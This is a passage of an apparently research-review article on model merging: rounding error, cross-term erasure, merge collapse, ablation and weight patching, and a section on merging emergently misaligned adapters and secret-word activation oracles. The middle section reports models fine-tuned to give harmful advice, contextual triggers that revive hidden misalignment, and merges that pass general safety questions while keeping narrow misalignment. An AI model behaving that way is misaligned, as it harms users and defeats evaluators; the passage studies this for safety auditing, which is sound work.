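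Zhu wrote down 81 predictions and pass marks before collecting the data for each. Of the first fourteen, seven held, four failed and three were partly right. Several of the failures contradicted Zhu's preferred account, which makes the log more believable.

### When the measurement is mostly rounding error

The first measurements of local generation were wrong. Language models often run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are $1/128\approx0.0078$ apart.

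Suppose each skill in the two-weight network adds 0.05 instead of 0.5. For an input of 1, the four outputs are 1, 1.05, 1.05 and 1.1025, so the true cross-term is 0.0025. Rounding those outputs to bfloat16 gives 1, 1.0469, 1.0469 and 1.1016, and the cross-term becomes 0.0078, about three times the true value. Each output is off by less than 0.4%, but the subtraction cancels nearly everything except the errors.

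When Zhu recomputed $G$ in 32-bit arithmetic, it shrank to between 14% and 23% of its former size, and its direction was only weakly aligned with the original (median cosines of 0.15 and 0.24). Zhu estimates that rounding error made up 75 to 90% of the naive measurement. The error also made every combination of tasks and prompts seem to generate almost the same amount of cross-term in bfloat16, between 0.0101 and 0.0116, although the amounts differed by a factor of up to 3.4 in 32-bit arithmetic.

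Zhu checked that four identical runs gave a difference of exactly zero, but the check did not catch the problem. Rounding errors are repeatable, so the difference was always zero. The simulation of rounding noise also went wrong at first, because the simulated errors were so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounded them away. Rounding affects comparisons between two conditions less, because much of the error cancels, and the erasure experiments below all use 32-bit arithmetic.

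### A ratio read from the output

The *output-side ratio* measures non-additivity in the model's predictions. A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities. The additive prediction $p_{\text{add}}$ comes from adding the logits of A and B and subtracting those of the base model. The ratio is

$$R=\frac{\text{mean}_x\ \mathrm{JSD}(p^{AB},\,p_{\text{add}})}{\text{mean}_x\ \mathrm{JSD}(p^{AB},\,p^{0})},$$

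where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The numerator is the interaction, and the denominator is the merge's total movement away from the base model.

Zhu and colleagues compared a merge of code and safety with a merge of code and mathematics on the same 60 code prompts. On the plain prompts, $R$ was 6.9 percentage points higher for code and safety. The gap fell to 0.3 points when they put the prompts into the instruction template used in training, but it was 12.5 points in a chat template that was not used to train the adapters. For the code and safety merge, $R$ fell in the training template because its denominator grew about thirteenfold, while the interaction itself did not shrink. Anyone who tests a merge only in its training format could therefore wrongly conclude that the interaction had gone away.

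A high ratio does not necessarily mean that two skills conflict, either. Merging two code adapters that differ only in their random seed gave the highest ratio on code prompts, 9.3%, compared with 8.5% for code and safety and 2.5% for code and mathematics. That merge doubles the movement in one direction, so some of the ratio probably comes from the network's curvature.

### Erasing the cross-term

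To find out what the cross-term does, Zhu removes it during a run. At a chosen layer, the merged model's hidden state at the last prompt token becomes

$$h_\ell^{AB}-\lambda I_\ell,$$

and the remaining layers carry on as usual. With $\lambda=1$ this puts the model exactly in the additive state.

Any disturbance of this size might change the output, so Zhu also tried displacements of the same length in other directions. The last column of the table gives the results for the code and safety skills on code prompts, averaged over three seeds, five layers and three merging strengths.

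| Displacement | Explanation it tests | Reduction in $R$ |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the cross-term | – | 0.025 |
| Additive state built with the wrong second task | Any step towards a sum of tasks helps | −0.029 |
| The right states combined with the wrong signs | Any mixture of those states helps | −0.042 |
| Additive state from another prompt | The prompt does not matter | −0.012 |
| Random direction | Any disturbance helps | −0.006 |

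Removing the cross-term lowered $R$ by about 19%, while every control raised it. This result is partly circular, because $R$ measures the distance to an additive prediction and the erasure moves the model to an additive state. But the reduction is not automatic, since erasure at layer 25 raised $R$ in two of the three seeds for code and mathematics.

The effect of an erasure depends heavily on the layer where it happens. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 28 layers. After an erasure at layer 3 or 8, the cross-term grew back by the end of the network to 99 or 100% of its original length, in almost the same direction (a cosine of 0.99). It grew back to 94% after an erasure at layer 14 and 84% after one at layer 20. The early erasures had almost no effect on $R$, while those at layers 20 and 25 reduced it by 0.026 to 0.058. Zhu had predicted that the regrowth would be partial.

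The two-weight network helps explain regrowth. Its hidden state between the layers is already additive, so there is nothing to erase there, and the second layer still produces the $0.25x$ term. Similarly, in the language model, the weights of A and B remain after an erasure, and each set still acts on states that the other has changed.

### Erasing it from a collapsed merge

Merges of two adapters at normal strength lose almost nothing on these tests, so an erasure had no damage to repair. Zhu therefore looked for a merge that fails. Adding all six task vectors at 1.5 times their trained strength lowered the code score from about 0.9 to 0.40, 0.19 and 0.67 in the three seeds. With six tasks, the cross-term is what remains after subtracting the base model's state and all six separate shifts.

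Erasing the cross-term at layer 25 left the code score exactly the same in all three seeds. Adding a second copy lowered the score from 0.40 to 0 in one seed and from 0.67 to 0.22 in another. None of the late layers Zhu tried met the pass mark of recovering a quarter of the lost score.

This first test is weaker than it sounds because it alters only one position in the text, close to the end of the network, while every later token forms its own cross-term. In a follow-up that addressed most of this weakness, Zhu ran the base model, the six single-task models and the merge side by side on the same text, and held the merge in the additive state at every position in the prompt and the answer. The scores were then between 0.25 and 0.39. One seed regained 27% of what it had lost, and the other two got worse.

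Zhu concludes from this that collapse comes from the separate displacements, the shifts in hidden state that each task vector causes by itself. In the follow-up, the late layers received the sum of those shifts with the interaction removed, and the model still failed, but weakening all the task vectors restored performance. The conclusion fits the finding by Cao and colleagues that distance between the specialists' hidden states predicts failed merges.

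The code specialist scored about 0.9 on its own, so its shift alone does no harm. The experiment does not show whether any of the other five separate shifts would ruin code performance by itself or whether only the sum is harmful.

Removing a quarter of the cross-term at every position raised the code score in all three seeds, by 0.24, 0.10 and 0.01, although it also made the specialist's own answers less probable. This does not fit the conclusion well, because removing part of a cross-term that plays no part in collapse should not produce a large gain. Zhu has no explanation for the result. The experiment would be worth repeating with more seeds, since a gain of 0.24 is large if it is real.

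If the sum of the shifts is the problem, a repair should aim for something other than the additive state. Eliasof (2026), in *CrossMean*, allows for the altered inputs that each merged layer receives. The method picks the layer's weights $W$ to minimise

$$\sum_t\big\|\tilde X_tW^\top-X_tW_t^\top\big\|^2,$$

where $\tilde X_t$ holds the altered inputs, $X_t$ holds the inputs inside specialist $t$, and $W_t$ is that specialist's layer. The target is thus the output that the specialist itself produces. The full method also averages over networks partway between the merge and the specialist. On sets of eight tasks, it beat an older method that measures inputs only inside the specialists, for all five image models tested and for BERT.

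### The size of the displacement

Larger merges also suggest that collapse is related to the displacements. *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (Lee, Eo and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 merges from four model families, most of them combining full specialist models rather than adapters. Seven performed far below their base model, and fifteen stayed near or above it. The average size of the weight changes, scaled by the strength of the merge, completely separated the two groups, and the smallest value among the failures was 21 times the largest among the rest. Sign conflict was related to failure in the opposite direction from the one expected, as the failed merges tended to have less of it.

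All seven failures are Qwen2.5 models, and five include a version of Qwen2.5-Coder, so they are far from independent. Lee and colleagues provide more convincing evidence from a pair they trained themselves, one copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B on Japanese web text and another on medical abstracts. After a billion tokens each, the merged model scored 55.4%, close to the base model's 56.1%. After about another billion tokens each at five times the learning rate, each specialist was better in its own subject, but the merged model scored 35.8%, as the researchers had predicted.

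They also shrank a failing update without changing its direction. Their plain merge of the 7-billion-parameter mathematics and code models averaged 49.5% over six benchmarks, compared with 68.0% for the base model. At 2.2% of its original length, the same update gave 68.1%, but an update that small leaves little more than the base model, so this is hardly a successful merge. Their own method, PRISM, makes an equally short update but concentrates it on 0.1% of the weights it merges. It prevented the collapse, averaging 67.8%, but did not preserve the mathematics skill. On a test of hard mathematics it scored 30.2%, below both the mathematics specialist (53.6%) and the base model (38.2%).

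These results can't show whether the cross-term matters. Halving two updates halves their separate effects but cuts the cross-term to roughly a quarter, so shrinking the updates would help whether the damage came from the separate effects or the cross-term. Only erasing the cross-term while holding the updates at fixed strength, as Zhu did, can distinguish the two causes. Lee and colleagues also merged only the feed-forward blocks in their main comparisons and left the attention weights at their base values, which may have caused some of the damage.

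### Which measures rank the merging methods correctly?

A practical measure should at least give the better merging method the better score. Zhu compared the output-side ratio with two *state-space measures*, which use hidden states instead of predictions. One is representation bias, the average distance between the merged model's hidden states and a specialist's. The other is the *state residual*, the length of the cross-term relative to the distance between the merged model's hidden state and the base model's.

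The four merging methods were task arithmetic, TIES, DARE, and trimming (the first step of TIES, followed by plain addition). The 1.5B columns come from the six-task collapse, and the 7B columns from a merge of three adapters at twice their trained strength, tested on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and HumanEval (short programs that must pass unit tests).

| Method | Code score, 1.5B | $R$ | Bias | State residual | GSM8K, 7B | HumanEval, 7B |
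|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIES | 0.84 | 0.93 | 26.7 | 2.00 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Trimming | 0.73 | 0.77 | 31.2 | 2.22 | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.42 | 0.64 | 38.1 | 2.33 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| DARE | 0.18 | 0.68 | 44.7 | 2.37 | 0.31 | 0.06 |

At 1.5B, both state-space measures ranked the methods correctly, while $R$ was highest for the best method. The state-space measures did so again at 7B, on both GSM8K and HumanEval. In the deepest collapse at 7B, $R$ was nearly unrelated to the scores (a rank correlation of −0.2), and its values for the four methods were within 0.06 of one another.

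The reversal at 1.5B depends partly on the choice of reference. Zhu and colleagues had built each method's additive prediction from that method's own single-task versions. When all four methods shared one reference, $R$ no longer ranked them backwards, but it barely differed between them. Zhu and colleagues had already found that the additive prediction overshoots for TIES, whose combined update is smaller than the sum of its parts. $R$ was more useful at 7B, where it ranked the methods correctly in seven of nine combinations of seed and strength.

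Four methods make a small test, since a random ranking would be exactly right one time in 24. The state-space measures may also be tracking something simpler, the length (norm) of the merged update. With a drop rate $p$, DARE multiplies the expected squared length of a task vector by $1/(1-p)$, so dropping 90% of the entries makes it about $\sqrt{10}\approx3.2$ times as long. In the merge of mathematics and code models by Lee and colleagues, the DARE update was 2.85 times as long as the plain average and the TIES update 0.80 times. The methods failed in the same order in Zhu's tests, so the norm alone might have ranked them just as well.

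The state residual is built from the cross-term, so a large cross-term can accompany bad merges, and even help rank merges, without causing the failures.

### Which collapses did the test cover?

The findings about the structure of the cross-term have been replicated more widely than the result about collapse. Erasure also lowered $R$ in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-1B, and the controls again did worse. But those runs merged pairs of adapters, and the merged models still worked.

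Zhu tested erasure in only two collapses, both in Qwen2.5 models with LoRA adapters. The second was the 7B merge at double strength, where erasure recovered at most 4% of the lost performance. Adding a second copy of the cross-term lowered the code test score by only 0.006 to 0.049. Since neither change had much effect, this case gives little evidence about the cause of the collapse. Zhu ran the persistent erasure, the strongest test, only on the six-task merge at 1.5B.

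The tests also measure a different loss from the one in the harm classifier. On the 1.5B code test, the base model scored 0.958 and the code specialist 0.917, so the collapsed merge had lost an ability the base model already had. It is not known whether a specialist's own contribution disappears for the same reason.

Both collapses also came from very strong merges. Six task vectors added at 1.5 times their normal strength produce an update nine times as long as their plain average. At normal strength, the same six lowered the code score by only 0.12 on average. The Gemma classifier failed under plain averaging, where its update may have been too small rather than too large.

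Merging the classifier with its base model, as suggested earlier for Gemma, would supply one of the four models needed to measure the cross-term for Gemma. If that half-strength classifier could still grade harm, holding the full merge in the additive state would show whether the interaction or the refusal model's own shift is responsible for the collapse.

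## Merging misaligned and auditing models: one set of weights, two rates of loss

The collapsed merges in the previous section lost a coding skill that the base model already had. In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, Zhou and Rodolà (2026) mostly studied behaviour that the base model does not show, so any loss in a merge is a loss of what fine-tuning added. Each of their misaligned adapters produces two such behaviours. When merging weakens an adapter, one behaviour usually fades before the other, and the adapter's norm cannot be used to tell which one is left.

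### Broad and narrow misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) describe the first known case, in which GPT-4o was trained only to write insecure code and then suggested violence as a way to make money quickly. They count a model trained on bad medical advice as emergently misaligned only if it also behaves badly outside medicine, and only if that behaviour is not merely a loss of ability.

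Zhou and Rodolà used four public LoRA adapters, two trained on bad medical advice and two on risky financial advice. Each pair had one adapter for Qwen2.5-14B and one for Llama-3.1-8B. They measured broad misalignment with eight general questions, on topics such as boredom and ruling the world. To measure the narrow behaviour, they rewrote the same eight questions to fit the adapter's field. The finance version of the boredom question is "I'm waiting in a bank and I feel bored. What should I do?"

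A language model grades each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. *Retention* compares the merged model's score with the original adapter's, after subtracting the base model's score from both:

$$\text{retention}=\frac{s_{\text{merged}}-s_{\text{base}}}{s_{\text{original}}-s_{\text{base}}}.$$

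The base models never gave a misaligned answer, so the subtraction changes nothing for these adapters. It matters on yes/no tests, where guessing scores 50%. If accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, the plain ratio is 89%, but the model has kept only 75% of its advantage over guessing. The "47% retained" tool-use score in the first section does not include this correction.

### Weakening one adapter

To weaken a misaligned adapter gradually, Zhou and Rodolà mixed it with a benign adapter that someone had trained for an unrelated task:

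$$\Delta W(\lambda)=(1-\lambda)\,\Delta W_{\text{misaligned}}+\lambda\,\Delta W_{\text{benign}}.$$

They first scaled the benign update to the same length as the misaligned one in each weight matrix. With the medical adapter for Qwen at $\lambda=0.4$, the merged model kept 10% of the broad misalignment and 37% of the narrow misalignment. Across the four adapters and seven values of $\lambda$, the narrow behaviour survived significantly better in 22 of 28 comparisons, and the broad behaviour survived significantly better in none. Most of the other six come from the ends of the $\lambda$ range, where the merged model had lost very little or nearly all of the misalignment.

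Merging the Llama adapters with two further partners, one trained on mathematics and one on retrieval, gave significant gaps in 22 of another 28 tests. The 56 tests are far from independent, since they reuse four adapters from two model families. The researchers merged only LoRA adapters, so the gap may not appear when whole models are merged.

The gap varies a good deal. The table shows the percentage of each behaviour that survived when the partner was an adapter of random numbers and $\lambda$ was 0.25.

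| Adapter | Broad misalignment | Narrow misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, medical | 38 | 67 |
| Qwen, financial | 87 | 88 |
| Llama, medical | 36 | 56 |
| Llama, financial | 60 | 68 |

The financial adapter for Qwen had barely begun to lose either behaviour at this point. Zhou and Rodolà also had to write the finance questions themselves, while the medical ones came with the adapters, so the medical results are the better evidence.

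The scoring is fairly reliable. With different values for the two cutoffs, there were still between 19 and 22 significant gaps and no reversals. A second language model's labels for which answers were misaligned mostly matched the first's ($\kappa=0.79$, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), and one human agreed on 90% of 62 answers. The small number of questions is a bigger weakness because, as Domingues and colleagues point out, measured misalignment can depend heavily on which questions researchers ask.

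When the lengths were not matched, the mathematics adapter still gave a significant gap at all five mixing weights tested, so the matching did not create the gap. The retrieval adapter removed both behaviours when it made up only 10% of the mixture, which left nothing to compare.

### Why one factor can produce two rates

At $\lambda=0.4$, every entry of the misaligned update is 60% of its original size, so the update's direction is unchanged and its norm is 40% lower in every layer. These figures are the same for both behaviours, yet one is at 10% and the other at 37%. No norm or cosine of this update, for the whole network or any part of it, could distinguish them. The partner isn't needed to produce this ordering, since Zhou and Rodolà saw it when they shrank the adapters without mixing anything in.

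The narrow behaviour may simply have been strong enough to survive some weakening, like the weight row in the first section that kept firing after averaging halved its update.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found a pattern that would explain this. They fine-tuned several models on insecure code or bad advice and asked each one 822 varied questions. The farther a question's hidden state lay from the training data in the base model, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer was. The average rank correlation was −0.73, but it was computed on averages of up to 20 questions, which makes it look stronger than it is for single questions. A general question about boredom is presumably farther from medical training data than one set in a hospital. The adapter would then affect the answer to the boredom question less, and a smaller cut would remove the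 effect. One could test this by checking whether the most distant questions are the first to get normal answers as $\lambda$ rises.

The two behaviours also seem to appear in the reverse order during training. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models learning to write insecure code had acquired an average of 93% of that skill before broad misalignment appeared.

Zhou and Rodolà prefer to explain the gap by redundancy, meaning that many different parts of the adapter can support the narrow behaviour but not the broad one. When they deleted random entries from the adapters, narrow misalignment survived better than broad in all 30 comparisons. But deleting a random quarter of the entries also removes about a quarter of the adapter's effect, unless the remaining entries are scaled up as in DARE. The results look much like those of simply weakening the adapter. With a random 75%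 of its entries, the medical adapter for Llama kept 36% of its broad and 59% of its narrow misalignment, compared with 36% and 56% in the table above. The deletion test may therefore measure the same thing as weakening the whole adapter.

A similar problem affects their comparison of large and small weights. The largest quarter of the Qwen medical adapter's entries kept 74% of the broad misalignment and 86% of the narrow, while a random quarter kept none of either. But the largest entries account for much more than a quarter of the update's squared length, so keeping them preserves more of its strength. Scaling both sets to the same length would show whether anything else distinguishes them.

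The choice of merging rule changed how much of both behaviours survived. The table gives percentages for the Qwen medical adapter at $\lambda=0.2$.

| Rule | Broad misalignment | Narrow misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 55 | 70 |
| DARE | 56 | 76 |
| DARE-TIES | 39 | 59 |
| TIES | 26 | 50 |

TIES is supposed to protect specialists from interference, but it removed the most.

### Passing the general test

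A merged model can therefore look safer than it is, as Zhou and Rodolà warn. At $\lambda=0.4$, a tester who asked only the general questions would find a tenth of the original misalignment, but more than a third remained on medical questions. Passing a test for one behaviour is weak evidence about another, even when the same weights produced both. Anyone who merges an adapter of doubtful origin should test the merged model in the field where the adapter was trained.

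Diluting the training data has a similar effect. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained six models on mixtures of half bad advice and half ordinary chat. Only one showed much broad misalignment, but the models still gave the narrow bad advice.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that the broad misalignment can also come back. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat. The model gave misaligned answers to general questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 22.3% when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, a format that resembled the insecure-code training data. They also trained a model on recipes, 20% of which were for poisonous fish dishes. None of its answers to someone bored on a road trip were misaligned, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing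 trip were.

Zhou and Rodolà may not have measured what they call the trained behaviour. They built their field-specific questions the same way as the fishing question, by moving a general question into the training subject. Dubiński and colleagues count bad answers to such questions as emergent misalignment triggered by the context. A question about being bored in a bank isn't a request for financial advice, so the merging result may compare misalignment near the training subject with misalignment far from it. The two rates of loss hold under either interpretation, but testing the merges on new requests for medical advice would measure the trained behaviour more directly.

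### When both adapters are misaligned

Zhou and Rodolà also merged the medical and financial adapters with each other. Retention here is the merged model's broad misalignment as a percentage of the weighted average for the two original models. It stayed between 83% and 96% at every mixing weight, including those not shown in the table.

| $\lambda$ | Qwen, misaligned partner | Qwen, benign partner | Llama, misaligned partner | Llama, benign partner |
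|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89 | 78 | 92 | 77 |
| 0.3 | 83 | 37 | 88 | 19 |
| 0.4 | 96 | 10 | 83 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 95 | 1 | 92 | 1 |

An equal merge halves each adapter's strength. Merging one misaligned adapter with a benign one keeps about 1% of the behaviour, but merging the two misaligned adapters keeps more than 90%, so they must change the weights in much the same direction. In the weight-row example, this would be like averaging two specialists that had both learned (100, 1), which leaves the row unchanged. The same adapter can merge very well or very badly depending on its partner, as Zhou and colleagues argued from image models.

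There is some evidence that such models share internal mechanisms. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports advice. They ranked 368 attention heads by how far each moved the base model's hidden state in a direction associated with misaligned answers. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. Two random sets of five would share 0.07 heads on average, so this overlap is well beyond chance, unlike the overlap between the harm classifier's heads and the refusal model's.

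Replacing the top five heads' outputs with those of the base model cut the rate of misaligned answers from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial model and from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical one. Haseeb and Tahir also copied the outputs of the three shared heads from one model into another, which restored 59% to 119% of those heads' usual effect on the preference for misaligned answers. Both tests used only nine questions.

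Zhou and Rodolà merged only the medical and financial models, and other misaligned models may not combine so well. In Olmo-3.1-32B, Li and colleagues found that the directions associated with misalignment had a cosine of 0.77 between the medical and financial models but −0.04 between the medical and insecure-code models. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model raised its misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%. A merge of the medical and insecure-code models might lose its broad misalignment much as a merge with a benign adapter does, although both parents would test as broadly misaligned.

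A high retention figure also doesn't show that the merged model misbehaves in the same ways as its parents. Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately and found that models with nearly equal overall rates could have very different rates of each kind.

### Merging models that read hidden states

The other experiments concern *activation oracles*, language models trained to answer questions about another model's hidden states. Karvonen and colleagues add those hidden states to the oracle's own at an early layer and ask it a question in ordinary English. The training tasks include yes/no classification, such as whether a review is positive, and questions about the other model's instructions.

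One test of an oracle is whether it can find a model's secret word. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained 20 models to give hints about a word without saying it (*Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, 2025). Each model had to infer its word from example hints, because the word never appeared in its training data. Zhou and Rodolà treat finding these words as an emergent ability of the oracles, because the oracles were not trained to do it.

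The merges combined an oracle trained only on classification with one trained only on questions about instructions, and were compared with an oracle trained jointly on both tasks. On Qwen3-8B, the joint oracle found the secret word 23.7% of the time, and neither parent did so more than 9.5% of the time. The merges scored between 6.2% and 12.6%. The best merge beat both parents, but by much less than the joint oracle did. It kept 53% of the joint oracle's secret-word score and 84% of its advantage over guessing in classification.

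To explain the shortfall, Zhou and Rodolà looked for the weighted sum of the parents' updates that comes closest to the joint oracle's:

$$\min_{\alpha,\beta}\ \|\Delta W_{\text{joint}}-\alpha\,\Delta W_{\text{class}}-\beta\,\Delta W_{\text{instr}}\|^2.$$

The best weighted sum captured only 37% of the joint update's squared length on Qwen3-8B and 30% on Gemma-2-9B. Choosing separate values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each weight matrix raised these figures to 40% and 33%. The paper concludes that no weighted merge can produce the ability.

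The distance alone doesn't prove that, because networks with very different weights can do the same job. The merges were just as far away and kept most of the classification ability. A second joint oracle, trained with a different random seed, would be a useful control. If the first joint oracle's update also captured little of the second's, a low figure would be normal even between two working oracles. The failed merges are better evidence, though they cover only the rules and mixing weights that Zhou and Rodolà tried.

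### A component that scores zero alone

Zhou and Rodolà then split the joint update into two parts: the best sum of the parents' updates, $P$, and the residual, $R=\Delta W_{\text{joint}}-P$. On Qwen3-8B, $R$ accounts for 63% of the joint update's squared length. Adding $R$ alone to the base model gave a score of 0% on every secret word, while adding $P$ alone gave 9.7%. When they added $P+\gamma R$, the score rose almost linearly with $\gamma$, reaching 23.7% at $\gamma=1$.

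The full recovery at the end follows by definition, since $P+R$ is the joint oracle. The zero result is more informative. Most of the update, by squared length, produces no measurable ability on its own, yet the rest works much better with it.

A component can score zero in isolation and still be useful inside the whole model. Suppose both weights in the two-weight network $y=w_2w_1x$ are 0 in the base model. Setting either weight alone to 1 leaves the output at 0, but setting both to 1 gives $x$. With $w_1$ fixed at 1, the output changes linearly as $w_2$ goes from 0 to 1.

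Zhou and Rodolà list cosines of −0.43 and −0.53 between the residual and the classification oracle's update. These figures need checking, because the residual from a best fit of this kind must be perpendicular to both parents' updates. Zhou and Rodolà may have calculated them from a different subtraction. If the residual they tested did point partly opposite to the oracle's update, the residual's zero score would be less surprising.

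It is also uncertain whether both parents lack the secret-word ability. Karvonen and colleagues tested a Gemma oracle trained only on questions about instructions. It scored 4.4% on the secret-word task when given the hidden states for the whole prompt and 21.6% when given the hidden state of one well-chosen token. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that oracle scores can also mislead on yes/no questions. On one task, an oracle was right only 50% of the time because it nearly always answered "no", but ranking cases by how strongly it leaned towards "yes" placed a true case above a false one 83% of the time. Repeating the merges with single-token inputs would show whether joint training creates the secret-word ability or only makes it easier to bring out.

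## Ablation, patching and weight transplants: what each test of a component can show

Removing a part of a network and adding it back can lead to opposite conclusions about whether the part matters, as happened with the residual of the activation oracle's update. Removal tests whether the part is *necessary* for a skill in the model that loses it, and addition tests whether it is *sufficient* for the skill in the model that receives it.

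### Removing a component or restoring it

To ablate a component, researchers run the model on a prompt and overwrite the component's output before later layers read it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe three common replacement values:

- Zero ablation sets the output to zero.
- Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of prompts.
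- Resample ablation uses the component's output on a different prompt, usually repeated over many prompts.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies between prompts, while zero ablation also deletes whatever is constant. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) notes that mean ablation measures the effect of substituting one average output, while resample ablation averages the effects of substituting many real ones. If a component outputs 1 on half the prompts and −1 on the rest, mean ablation sets its output to 0, a value it never takes.

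Patching can run in the other direction, from a working run into a failing one.

| Test | What the researcher changes | What a large effect shows |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Output becomes zero | The behaviour needs this output, including any constant part |
| Mean or resample ablation | Output becomes an average, or comes from another prompt | The behaviour needs what the output carries about this prompt |
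| Activation patching | A failing run gets the output from a working run | The output is sufficient, given the rest of the failing run |
| Weight patching | A failing model gets a working model's weights for one component | The weights are sufficient, given the failing model's inputs to them |

If a skill needs two heads at once, removing either head breaks the skill, and restoring only one after both are removed does nothing. If either head is enough, removing one does nothing, and restoring one after both are removed brings the skill back. Heimersheim and Nanda call these arrangements AND and OR gates. A researcher who runs only the removal test or only the restoration test will miss the heads in one of them.

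Patching and ablation also measure different quantities. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) gives a construction whose simplest case has two components. The model adds their outputs and answers "A" if the sum is positive and "B" if it is negative. On one prompt both components output 1, so the sum is 2. On another both output −0.5, so the sum is −1. Copying one component's output from the first prompt to the second gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which flips the answer to "A". Zeroing that component on the second prompt gives −0.5, so the answer stays "B". The patch changes the sum by 1.5, the difference between the component's outputs on the two prompts, while the ablation changes it by 0.5, the size of its output on the second prompt. In a small trained transformer, patching one feed-forward block flipped 85% of answers, but ablating the weights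 at the same place left 57% of answers correct.

### Weight patching

Copying a component's output from the specialist into the base model can restore a skill even if fine-tuning never changed that component. In the two-weight network $y=w_2w_1x$, suppose fine-tuning raised $w_1$ from 0 to 1 and left $w_2$ at 1. Copying the second layer's output restores the skill, although that layer only passes on what the first layer computes. When weights are copied instead, only $w_1$ restores the skill, because $w_2$ is the same in both models.

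Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, use this difference to look for the components that store a skill. They compared base and instruction-tuned Llama models on six kinds of instruction, such as writing in capital letters or using no commas. The prompts come from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. An open-ended answer has no single correct next word, so they measured an internal state instead:

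1. Run the tuned model on prompts with and without the instruction, and average the differences in its hidden state. This gives a direction $v$ associated with the instruction.
2. Choose the layer where adding $v$ to the base model best restores the behaviour.
3. Score a model $M$ on a prompt $x$ by the similarity $F(M,x)$ between its hidden state at that layer and $v$.
4. Replace one component's weights in the base model with the tuned model's weights, and measure the score again on the same prompt.

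The result for component $c$ is the share of the gap that its weights close, averaged over prompts:

$$E_w(c)=\mathbb E_x\left[\frac{F(M_{\text{base}}^{c\leftarrow\text{tuned}},x)-F(M_{\text{base}},x)}{F(M_{\text{tuned}},x)-F(M_{\text{base}},x)}\right].$$

A value of 0 means the transplant restored nothing, and 1 means it closed the whole gap. For comparison, they also copied each component's activation from the tuned model into the base model on the same prompt.

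On the capital-letters task, activation patching pointed mostly to attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching pointed to neurons (single feed-forward units) in early layers. Ablating a few of the heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring those heads alone recovered little. Ablating the early neurons reduced performance even more, and restoring them recovered much more of it. Sun and colleagues conclude that early neurons store the response to the instruction, middle heads gather it and pass it on, and later neurons turn it into text.

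There is good evidence that these heads relay a signal, but the test is biased towards finding storage in early neurons. A transplanted component still receives the base model's inputs, so a late component that stores part of a skill but depends on changes in earlier layers will score close to zero. The transplant also includes all of a neuron's weights but only a head's query and output matrices. It leaves out the key and value matrices, which several heads can share, so the score does not reflect any changes fine-tuning made there.

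Exact weight patching is slow. Testing the neurons took about 25 hours for the 3-billion-parameter model and 20 days for the 13-billion-parameter one. A gradient-based approximation took 6 and 28 seconds, but its top 1,000 neurons matched 80% of the exact top 1,000 for the smaller model and only 49% for the larger. The approximation is useful for choosing candidates, which then need the exact test.

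### Component scores as a guide to merging

Sun and colleagues also used the scores to merge specialists built on Llama-2-13B. Let $s_k(c)$ be specialist $k$'s score for component $c$, with negative scores set to zero. The merged component is

$$\theta^{(c)}=\theta_0^{(c)}+\sum_k\frac{s_k(c)}{\sum_m s_m(c)}\,\tau_k^{(c)}.$$

If only one specialist has a positive score for a component, the merge keeps that specialist's full change. If none does, it uses a plain average.

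This rule had a higher average score over six benchmarks than every earlier method in three of four combinations. The table also gives averages recalculated without IFEval. "Best earlier" is the other method that did best in that column.

| Specialists | Best earlier, all six | Component scores, all six | Best earlier, without IFEval | Component scores, without IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and instructions | 34.5 | 37.8 | 34.8 | 34.5 |
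| Code and mathematics | 33.7 | 33.2 | 35.7 | 34.9 |
| Instructions and mathematics | 36.7 | 37.7 | 37.9 | 37.6 |
| All three | 37.0 | 37.8 | 38.1 | 36.9 |

Without IFEval, an earlier method outscores Sun and colleagues' method in every comparison. Their method's advantage comes entirely from IFEval, the benchmark they used to develop the component analysis. If they also computed the merging scores on IFEval prompts, the comparison was biased toward their method. The code and instruction merge scored 54.0 on IFEval, compared with 35.5 for the instruction specialist. Preserving the specialist's components can't by itself explain this increase. A merge with the same scores shuffled among the components would show whether it matters which component gets which score.

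### Other components can make up for the loss

Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small scores "Mary" above "John" by a margin of 2.57. Three attention heads are mainly responsible for writing the name. But *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three lowers the margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the main heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

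To find backups, Gong and colleagues ablate each candidate head $u$ twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main set $S$:

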